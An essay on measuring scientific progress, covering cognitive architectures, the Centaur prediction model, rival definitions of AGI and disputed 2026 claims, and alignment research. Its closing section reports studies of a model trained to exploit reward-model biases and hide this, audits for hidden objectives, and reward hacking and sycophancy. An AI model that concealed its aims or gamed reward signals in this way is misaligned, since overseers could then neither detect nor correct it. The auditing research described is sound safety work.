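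James McClelland and colleagues, leading connectionists, warned that a push for breadth could distract researchers from small but informative failures. Their model of how people recognise letters in words fitted the data fairly well, but a critic showed that it got the exact form of one effect wrong. They traced the error to the model's lack of randomness before its final step, and built random variation into later models. Someone who wanted only rough coverage of many topics might have moved on without finding the cause of the error.

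Taatgen, though an ACT-R researcher himself, made perhaps the most serious objection. On this test, a theory earns credit for covering what people can do but loses hardly any for allowing what they can't. A program that can compute anything can imitate any behaviour, including behaviour that people never show. Prasad Tadepalli similarly compared architectures to programming languages, in which people can write both true and false theories. He also doubted that ACT-R deserved much credit for explaining why irregular verbs are common, since almost any learner needs more examples to master an exception.

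This criticism is only partly fair to ACT-R, which rules out some behavior and so lets critics look for counterexamples. For example, it can't respond to a visual stimulus by pressing a button in less than a tenth of a second. Taatgen added that it couldn't produce a language in which common verbs are regular and rare ones irregular.

### Meehl on weak predictions

From 1967 on, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that the usual tests of psychological theories rule out very little. He was writing mainly about "soft" areas such as clinical, social and personality psychology, where a theory typically predicts only the direction of a relationship, for instance that anxious students get lower marks. Researchers then check whether their data let them reject the "null hypothesis" that anxiety and marks are unrelated.

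Meehl objected that the null hypothesis is almost always false, because nearly everything about people is at least slightly related to everything else. He and David Lykken looked at 15 facts about some 57,000 school pupils in Minnesota, such as their religion and number of siblings. All 105 possible pairs of facts were related to a statistically significant degree.

Larger samples make it easier for a bad theory to pass a test of whether two traits are correlated in the direction it predicts. Suppose the correlation is 0.02, which is far too weak to matter in practice. In a study of 100 people, the standard error is about 0.1, so researchers will probably miss the correlation. With 57,000 people, the standard error is about 0.004, and the correlation is almost five times that, which is large enough to detect. A worthless theory then has about an even chance of passing, since it only has to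 guess the direction.

In physics, better measurement makes tests harder. Einstein's theory predicted that light passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian figure. The more precisely astronomers measure the angle, the fewer results count as a success. If each prediction allows only a tenth of the plausible results, a worthless theory has about one chance in 1,000 of passing three independent tests. If each prediction gives only the direction of the result, the chance is one in eight.

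In 1978 Meehl compared theories in soft psychology to old soldiers, who never die but fade away. When a study doesn't support a theory, its defenders can blame the questionnaire or the sample. Other studies get mixed results, and eventually researchers lose interest. An observer who counts only confirmed predictions could mistake this pattern for steady progress.

Some of ACT-R's predictions are less vulnerable to Meehl's criticism. Each step in an ACT-R model takes a definite time, and by 2003 Anderson's undergraduates were building models that predicted how long people would take on a task, without adjusting any numbers to fit the results.

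### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to generality in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into plain text, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn which pays more. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened earlier in the session, and called the result Centaur.

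The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. If a model gives probability *p* to the choice a person made, its error is −ln *p*. Centaur's average error was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64 percent. The table shows the other results converted in the same way. The specialised models are existing theories of particular tasks.

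| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines, three instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None |

With new participants, Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. In 1992, Steven Vere proposed a "cognitive decathlon" to reward theories that do well across many tasks, even if they don't beat every specialist. Binz and colleagues compare their results to winning 16 such decathlons.

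The results on new tasks vary in strength. With three slot machines, the specialised model did only slightly better than the 33 percent expected from guessing, but the researchers had set its parameters using a task with two machines. The logical reasoning items were based on a law-school admission test, whose questions normally have five options. If the experiment kept that format, guessing would have scored 20 percent, so doing better than Llama on these items is a low bar.

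Predicting someone's next choice is also easier after seeing the previous ones. The researchers therefore had Centaur work through three experiments using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a task with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. It explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did.

### Does Centaur bring a theory closer?

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. Centaur includes no proposal about the mental processes that produce people's choices, and it could probably learn to predict any data with statistical regularities, including data that didn't come from people. In one of Binz and colleagues' tests, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64 percent accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35 percent. This difference doesn't answer the objection,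 because Centaur had been trained on people's choices and might have predicted the agent's equally well if it had been trained on those.

Other critics looked for behaviour that no person would show, the kind of test Taatgen wanted. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory task where people usually manage about seven. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that when small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning, language models, including Centaur, gave clearly different answers from people. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) compared Centaur with specialised models in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They found that it predicted choices well, but that its behaviour differed systematically from people's when it generated its own choices. Binz and colleagues' three successful simulations are therefore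 not enough to show that Centaur can stand in for participants in general.

A high score may also come from patterns in the transcripts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that hidden regularities in the training data explain part of Centaur's success. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested a similar idea by replacing the instructions with an order to always give one particular answer. On some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices, which suggests it relied on cues other than the instructions.

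*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur isn't general at all, because in all 12,720 possible pairs of the 160 experiments, it has the same task of continuing a story about somebody in an experiment. This is a fair warning against counting each experiment as a separate mental ability. But the argument doesn't make Centaur's predictions less accurate, as the paper accepts, and any general predictor's work could be described as a single task.

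A harder test is whether a model can use what a person did in one experiment to predict what the same person will do in a different one. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to do this. Success would be evidence that something stable about the person affects behavior in both experiments, but a theory would still have to explain what it is.

Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step. Their best argument that this is possible is an example based on an earlier study, in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people count the good ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. This explanation fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original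 study, but much less well than Centaur. It scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that also penalises complexity, while Centaur scored 72.5.

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the suggested strategy had missed. There, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. B wins 2 to 1 on a simple count, but A wins 1 to 0.375 if the experts' ratings are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points, from most to least reliable. The researchers replaced the either-or strategy with a weighted average of the two scores, which favours A if the reliability-based score gets more than about 62 percent of the weight. The new strategy is easy to understand, and its misfit was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

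This is good evidence that an opaque model can help researchers find a better explanation. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is true, because the researchers changed the strategy after seeing which choices it had missed. By Lakatos's standard, they would also need to use it to predict new choices.

The averaged strategy counts as progress over the three original ones under the agreement rule, whether people value accurate prediction or explanation, because it fits the data better and is still easy to understand. The rule cannot be used to rank Centaur against the specialised models, since Centaur predicts better and they explain more. Fusion researchers can convert scientific gain into engineering gain if they know a machine's efficiencies, but cognitive scientists have no formula for converting accuracy into understanding. They can therefore accept all of Centaur's scores and still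 disagree about whether it has brought them closer to a theory of cognition.

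## Is AI research closer to artificial general intelligence?

People are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, so researchers measuring progress toward AGI often borrow lists of abilities from psychology. They also inherit psychologists' disagreements about what belongs on the lists. Even when everyone accepts a list, researchers have to decide how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses, and this choice can reverse the answer to whether AI is getting closer to AGI.

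### Four definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. To test a system against this definition, someone would have to list all such work, weight each kind by its value and calculate the share that the system does better than people. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this involves a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans this refers to and what the systems would be smarter at.

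*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. A system is "Competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" if it reaches the 99th. A Competent AGI has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues thought this level came closest to what many people had meant by AGI. They rated ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 one level lower, as "Emerging" AGI, but didn't supply a set of tests.

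Two more recent definitions come with a procedure. The table sets all four side by side.

| Definition | What a tester would measure | Who the system has to match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Share of economically valuable work at which the system does better | "Humans", not specified further |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Percentile on a wide range of cognitive tasks | Skilled adults |
| Ten-domain score (2025) | Points for abilities in ten domains | A well-educated adult |
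| Ten faculties (2026) | Percentile in each of ten faculties | A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school |

### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists built this theory over about a century by giving people many tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well at one memory task also tend to do well at another, for example, the two tasks probably draw on a common ability. Most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory to some extent.

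Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten domains, each worth 10 percent of an "AGI score", and divide the domains into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2 percent each. A tester might ask whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or what net force acts on an object moving at a constant speed in a straight line (none). A system that shows all the listed abilities scores 100 percent and counts as an AGI.

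The definition specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions. Testers can use the best tests available at the time and check the answers by hand, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But two testers may choose different questions and arrive at different scores. The domains also leave out movement, touch and the know-how of particular jobs, so Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat the score as a forecast of automation.

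They scored OpenAI's leading models of 2023 and 2025, with up to 10 points per domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
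| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models got no points for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling a story after a delay and sticking to a user's preferences over time. That result depends partly on what counts as remembering. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that models had gone surprisingly far by writing notes to themselves in a scratchpad. He considers whether a model keeps its memories there or in its weights, the numbers it learns in training, to be a detail. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to test for the underlying abilities that people have, because a system may complete a general task by compensating for an ability it lacks.

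Someone with severe amnesia might hold down a job by keeping a careful diary. Their employer could be satisfied, while a neurologist would still record a memory impairment. The employer's standard is the right one for an AI system if we want to know what it can do, but we need the neurologist's to judge whether it has the same abilities as a person.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a different list of ten faculties, based on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They recommend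 measuring speed separately rather than including it in the list, so GPT-5's low mark for speed would not count against it here.

Their procedure has three stages.

1. **Test the system.** Each faculty needs several tasks, of varying format and difficulty, that isolate particular abilities. Testers keep the tasks private, and an independent party audits both the tasks and the results.
2. **Test people.** A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools.
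3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. If it beats 640 of 1,000 people at reasoning, it is at the 64th percentile.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and ignore how it gets its results. A built-in scratchpad would therefore count as memory. They acknowledge the drawback that the same model seems more intelligent in a better harness, as a person might with a calculator.

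One proposal describes a system that scores above the human median in all ten cognitive faculties as able to match at least half of the people sampled. This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Mental abilities tend to go together, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties and normally distributed scores, only about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. Most people would therefore fail this standard. It may still be sensible for a machine meant to do many people's work, but a system could miss it and still have a better profile than most individuals.

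The paper's example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They say they are working with other researchers to develop better tests.

### Adding up strengths and weaknesses

Suppose an uneven system scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, while an even system scores 60 in all ten.

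| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 81 | 60 |
| Number of domains with at least 80 | 9 | 0 |
| Number of domains with at least 50 | 9 | 10 |
| Minimum | 0 | 60 |

The uneven system has the higher average but the lower minimum. A tester could also use a rule between these two, such as taking the square root of each score, averaging the roots and squaring the result, which penalises unevenness a little. The uneven system then gets 73 and the even system still gets 60. Using fourth roots and fourth powers penalises unevenness more, and the uneven system falls to 59, just behind the even system.

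Averaging a system's scores across abilities makes sense if strengths can make up for weaknesses, as in a decathlon. If one weakness can make the whole system useless, it makes sense to use the lowest score instead. An office assistant that can't hear music may be only slightly less useful, but one that forgets every instruction overnight may be useless, however well it reasons.

Each definition implies a rule:

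- **OpenAI's charter** counts the share of valuable work at which a system beats people. It could fail completely at the remaining work and still qualify.
- **Levels of AGI** also requires a standard on "most" tasks. If the scores above were percentiles among skilled adults and the domains covered equal numbers of tasks, the uneven system would be Expert and the even one only Competent.
- **The ten-domain score** is an average, with equal weights chosen to favour breadth.
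- **The ten faculties** come closest to a minimum rule. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses, so the even system would pass and the uneven one would not.

Google DeepMind's two frameworks therefore rank these systems in opposite orders. Hendrycks and colleagues effectively use a system's average score to measure progress and its lowest score to decide whether it has reached AGI, because the average can be 100 percent only if every score is. Below that, the average can be much higher than the lowest score. A system with an average of 90 percent could still be unable to store any long-term memories.

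The choice of rule matters less when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5. GPT-5 did better in seven domains and equally well in the other three, so it is at least as good by any rule that never penalises an improvement. But the size of the gain depends on the rule. The average rose by 30 points and the number of perfect domains rose from zero to two, while the minimum stayed at zero. If engineers gave GPT-5 a perfect long-term memory and changed nothing else, its average would rise by 10 points, to 67, but its minimum would rise from 0 to 30 percent, because speed would then be its lowest score.

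### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September 2026, after its largest training run so far. According to Fried, Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there" while leaving readers to decide for themselves. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an article that Siegler quotes.

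Brockman was more specific in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That claim depends on how many people's definitions a model meets. If 60 out of 100 people would call Astra an AGI, he is right, even though it doesn't meet the other 40 people's definitions. A survey of people's thresholds could test this, but he didn't cite one.

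Huang made his declaration three days later. The Next Web (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's campus there. OpenAI's official account had not used the term AGI. Huang had also said "We've achieved AGI" in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, described the term's meaning as hotly debated.

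On the podcast, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a standard that would have been fairly easy to check. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he didn't mention it in September. The analyst Gil Luria told her that Astra could theoretically build such a company, but that this would remain hypothetical until someone did it with an AI model or an AI agent did it alone. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, since Nvidia sells AI chips. This incentive is a good reason to ask him for evidence, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

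On 10 September the AGI Society compared the published evidence on Astra with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. These tests show how much researchers' ideas of general intelligence differ. Alan Turing's imitation game requires a machine to converse so that people can't tell it from a human. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. The coffee test, attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

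For both the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed components of general intelligence. OpenAI's own results covered areas including mathematics, computer use and professional work, and ranged from 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Because the tests differ in difficulty, an average of these percentages would mean little, and they don't show that Astra was further ahead of people in mathematics than in automation.

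The society also warned against combining the abilities of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof and that Astra then helped formalise and check it. A company's systems may together be able to do everything on a checklist even if no single system can.

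### Who disputed what?

Marcus responded to the launch the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which he labelled very tentative. He wrote that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance" and called the success on ARC-AGI impressive, but not proof of AGI. He expected the model to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world and thought the key question was how robust its new abilities were. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which Marcus co-wrote, argues more generally that impressive results on individual tasks aren't sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

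He was harsher about Huang, whom he accused of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replied that critics were moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the ten-domain definition but then appealed to ten harder tasks from a bet with the researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks do set a higher standard than matching a well-educated adult. But Marcus agreed to the bet at the end of 2024, before the ten-domain definition and long before Astra, so he didn't invent the tasks to deny that Astra was AGI.

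Pioneers of AGI research disagreed too. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Ben Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, but still reason better. Today's models, which train on much of the internet, are very far from that description.

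Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived years ago, and he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it already existed. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but he counts them as general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. By this definition, Astra is a more capable version of a kind of system that was already general. The definition is coherent, but it includes even barely articulate systems, so employers and governments can't learn much from it about what an AGI will be able to do.

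These disagreements were about whether AGI had arrived, and hardly anyone denied that Astra was an advance. The ARC Prize Foundation, as quoted by Information Age, saw "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but declined to call the model AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "the models are astounding" but that AGI had "absolutely" not arrived by the standard of a well-educated adult. Goertzel came closest to disputing the advance, because he saw more speed but no new ability. Even so, he said the speed let him get more done.

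The sceptic Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute in Sydney, openly judged Astra by its weakest abilities. He said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He may well be right, and this would count against a claim that Astra matches all human abilities, but not against a claim that it can do most valuable work.

### Forecasts of different events

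The same ambiguity affects forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

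| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
| Shane Legg, 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |

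The 69-year gap between the first two forecasts is strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap. The word "occupation" may make people think of a nurse's or teacher's whole job, and "task" of something small and well defined.

AI has changed a great deal since the survey, but the results are still a useful warning about wording because the respondents belonged to the same profession and answered in the same months. The change in forecasts between surveys may be more informative than the forecast dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for occupations moved 48 years earlier, so expectations shifted in the same direction even though researchers read "occupation" quite differently from "task".

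The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the 2026 panel's median date as 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests). These dates assume that the event happens this century. A forecaster who sees a 20 percent chance that it doesn't, and whose median date is 2050 if it does, sees only a 40 percent chance of it happening by 2050. The date by which that forecaster's overall chance reaches 50 percent is later.

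Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave his estimate in November. He has described minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. The panel's event is much more demanding. A system that outdid the top tenth of lawyers, accountants and software engineers would almost certainly meet Legg's standard, but a system might meet his standard with only ordinary skill in law.

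A newspaper that reported "AGI by 2028" and "AGI by 2050" as rival predictions would be misleading, because one person could consistently hold both by using different definitions of AGI. The forecasters probably also disagree about how fast AI will advance, but nobody can tell how much of the 20-year gap this explains unless the same people forecast both events. Even one researcher may work with several definitions, as Legg may have done, since he also co-wrote *Universal Intelligence*, *Levels of AGI* and the paper on the ten faculties.

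Investors make implicit forecasts of another event, faster economic growth. Halperin argues that an AI that greatly raised growth would also raise real (after-inflation) interest rates, by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. He told Roytburg that real rates had climbed three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but that Astra had added very little. He cited a study in which the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. If investors had already priced in rapid progress, yields would move only when a release surprised them, so the falls may mean that investors had expected more. But an investor could believe that AGI has arrived and still doubt that it will raise growth much.

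### Should researchers drop the goal?

Some researchers conclude that the field would be better off without AGI as a goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that this goal causes several harms, including an illusion of consensus. Vague goals encourage bad science, because nobody can say which experiment would count against them. A field may also adopt a goal because it attracts money or attention, without asking whether it is worth pursuing. And developers who aim at generality can put off deciding what a system is for and whom it should serve. The paper recommends having several goals that are more specific and giving people outside the field a larger say.

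Kapoor and Narayanan's more practical objection, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), is that no particular level of AI ability brings sudden economic effects, and that businesses and governments can't work out what to do from a company's announcement that it has built AGI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose success was obvious to everyone who saw the explosion.

The market's response in September fits this argument fairly well. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent, while those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company with close ties to OpenAI, rose 15 percent. Luria said shares in OpenAI's partners rose because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead. Investors could see that from the model's performance without deciding whether it was AGI. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant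 marketing term".

A third proposal is to replace the goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), co-written by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that humans aren't really general either. It proposes aiming for systems that can learn to outperform people at any important human task, and can do things that people lack the skill to do. This usefully moves attention from what a system already knows to how well it learns. But people who disagree about which work is valuable will also disagree about what is "important", so the new goal would probably be contested in much the same way.

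One argument for keeping AGI as a goal comes from its history. Goertzel recalls in Musser's article that in the 1990s, after years of disappointment in AI, colleagues thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was "a nutcase". The idea of AGI gave a small group of researchers a reason to work on broad abilities when most of the field worked on narrow ones, and people can share that ambition without agreeing on its exact end point.

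Breadth is also easy to neglect if every laboratory chooses its own specific goals. A developer that wants its model to write better software has little reason to find out that the model can't remember a story. The ten-domain score exposed that weakness because Hendrycks and colleagues chose in advance to cover a wide range of abilities, including those where the models were likely to do badly. A laboratory can test memory without mentioning AGI, but someone still has to decide which abilities to test, and without some idea of general ability it's unclear why these should include hearing and social understanding.

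The objections to the term AGI are strongest when it is used to announce an achievement or trigger a decision, because people then need to know exactly what has happened. They are weaker when it describes a direction for research. A company could report its systems' abilities individually without using the term, while its researchers kept looking for whatever the systems do worst.

### Has AI moved closer since 2023?

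The agreement rule requires checking each admissible definition separately. The table includes several that the four frameworks above don't cover.

| Definition | Evidence since 2023 | Is AI closer? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Rising success on freelance projects, but no measurement of the share of all work | Probably |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | None, because nobody has said which humans or at what | No measurement |
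| Levels of AGI | Large gains on many cognitive tests, but no standard set of tasks | Very probably |
| Ten-domain score | A rise from 27 to 57 percent by 2025 | Yes |
| Ten faculties | Hypothetical profiles only | No measurement |
| Efficient learning of any human skill (ARC Prize) | Large gains on unfamiliar puzzles and games | Yes, for the skills tested |
| Better reasoning from far less reading (Bach) | No test of this standard | No measurement |
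| Open-ended ability through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Already met by 2023 | No distance left |

The evidence on whether AI meets the charter's definition is less direct than it may seem. The Remote Labor Index covers only freelance projects and began in October 2025. OpenAI has its own test of professional tasks, GDPval, but published no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). That left open whether Astra met the company's definition.

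The strict form of the agreement rule requires a gain on every definition. It can't give a verdict, because some definitions have no measurements and Agüera y Arcas's had already been met, which left nothing to gain. The more sensible form requires a gain on at least one definition and a loss on none. As far as anyone has measured, AI meets that standard, with a large gain on the ten-domain score. The minimum rule doesn't change this result, because GPT-5's lowest score was no worse than GPT-4's.

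No one has recorded a loss under the unmeasured definitions, but that is only weak evidence that there was none. Models that reason much better probably rank higher in several of the ten faculties, but a gain in reasoning doesn't guarantee one in metacognition or social cognition. Researchers could fill much of this gap in measurement without agreeing on what AGI is. They would need good private tests of the neglected faculties, a sample of people to take them, and a 2023 model to compare with a current one.

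## Is alignment research closer to its goal?

Alignment researchers worry most about AI systems that don't exist yet, so they have to experiment on today's models. They disagree about what would count as a solution even for these models.

### Rival accounts of a solution

On one influential definition, a system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, gives the example of an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned if it thinks the person likes apples. Learning more about the person's tastes would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system. The training objective doesn't settle what the system is trying to do. Similarly, evolution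 selected people for leaving descendants, but that isn't what most people are trying to do.

Other researchers want a system with good values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the strictest version, "complete alignment", in which an AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection (Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*). A third account requires the system to behave as its developers specified under all conditions, even when they are unusual or nobody is watching. The imaginary researcher in a post by Anthropic's Sam Marks similarly wants AI systems to "robustly behave as their developers intend" (Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*).

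A few imaginary systems show how far these accounts can come apart.

| System | Tries to do what its operator wants | Has good values | Behaves as specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator prefers them | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Eagerly helps a fraudster | Yes | No | No, if the specification forbids fraud |
| Secretly gives a miser's money to famine relief | No | Arguably | No |
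| Obeys every rule, but only to earn a reward | No | No | Yes |

Carlsmith's own analysis is about outcomes. He is concerned with superintelligent AI, which would be vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. People fail on the alignment problem if they lose control, meaning that AI systems seek power in ways their users and designers didn't intend and end up dominant. Otherwise there are three possibilities:

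- **Avoiding the problem.** Nobody builds superintelligent agents. This is the current situation.
- **Handling it.** People build such agents and stay in control, but can't safely draw on the agents' main abilities. They might, for example, dare to use them only for mathematics.
- **Solving it.** People build the agents, stay in control, can safely draw on their main abilities, and so have access to the main benefits of superintelligence.

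This definition leaves the AI's motives open, so a superintelligent version of the rule-follower in the table could count as a solution. It is also weaker than it sounds, because one company could solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense while a less careful rival's rogue AI was already loose. Carlsmith considers stricter standards, such as safety at every level of capability, safety even in a race against reckless competitors, and permanent safety, but thinks people should first aim to get safe superintelligent help in meeting them.

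### Progress on one account and not another

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, an add-on that makes a language model describe habits it picked up in training. They made hundreds of models with known habits, such as playing down fire risks, and trained a single adapter to make each model report its own habit. They then attached the adapter to models that had not been used to train it.

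One of those models had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. All 52 of its known behaviours served this aim. When the researchers asked it 100 general questions, its answers disclosed 2 of the behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. None of its answers disclosed that it was pursuing high scores from the reward model.

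Someone who wants systems to behave as specified can count this as progress, because a developer who knows about 14 more deviations can try to correct them. The result is much less impressive on Christiano's definition, which concerns what the model was trying to do, because the adapter did not reveal that. It could still help investigators, who might infer the aim themselves from enough of the behaviours. In the exercise behind Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four teams identified the objective of the original version of this model.

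### Should alignment research have a score?

Marks argued in August 2025 that alignment researchers don't know how to tell whether their work is succeeding. He imagined a researcher who can't say whether fixing reward hacking (cheating to pass a test) would be real progress if sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) remained unchanged. People who design neural networks can judge their progress because they agree that a design is better if it predicts text more accurately for the same amount of computing. Marks wrote that without a similar measure, newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which projects deserve more money, and the field defers to a few prominent people who may be wrong.

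He proposed a score for one part of the field, alignment auditing, in which investigators look for hidden flaws in a model. Anthropic had just built AI agents that do this automatically, and one of them found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Researchers could give such an agent a new tool and measure how much more often it finds the planted flaws. An auditing researcher's job would then be to build tools that raise this success rate.

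Marks claimed only that the score was the right kind of measure, since there was just one high-quality test model for open-ended audits. Researchers would need many more, and would have to update them as AI changed. He also feared that researchers would develop tools that work only on models with planted flaws. One remedy would be to test auditors on released models whose flaws users had already discovered, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy.

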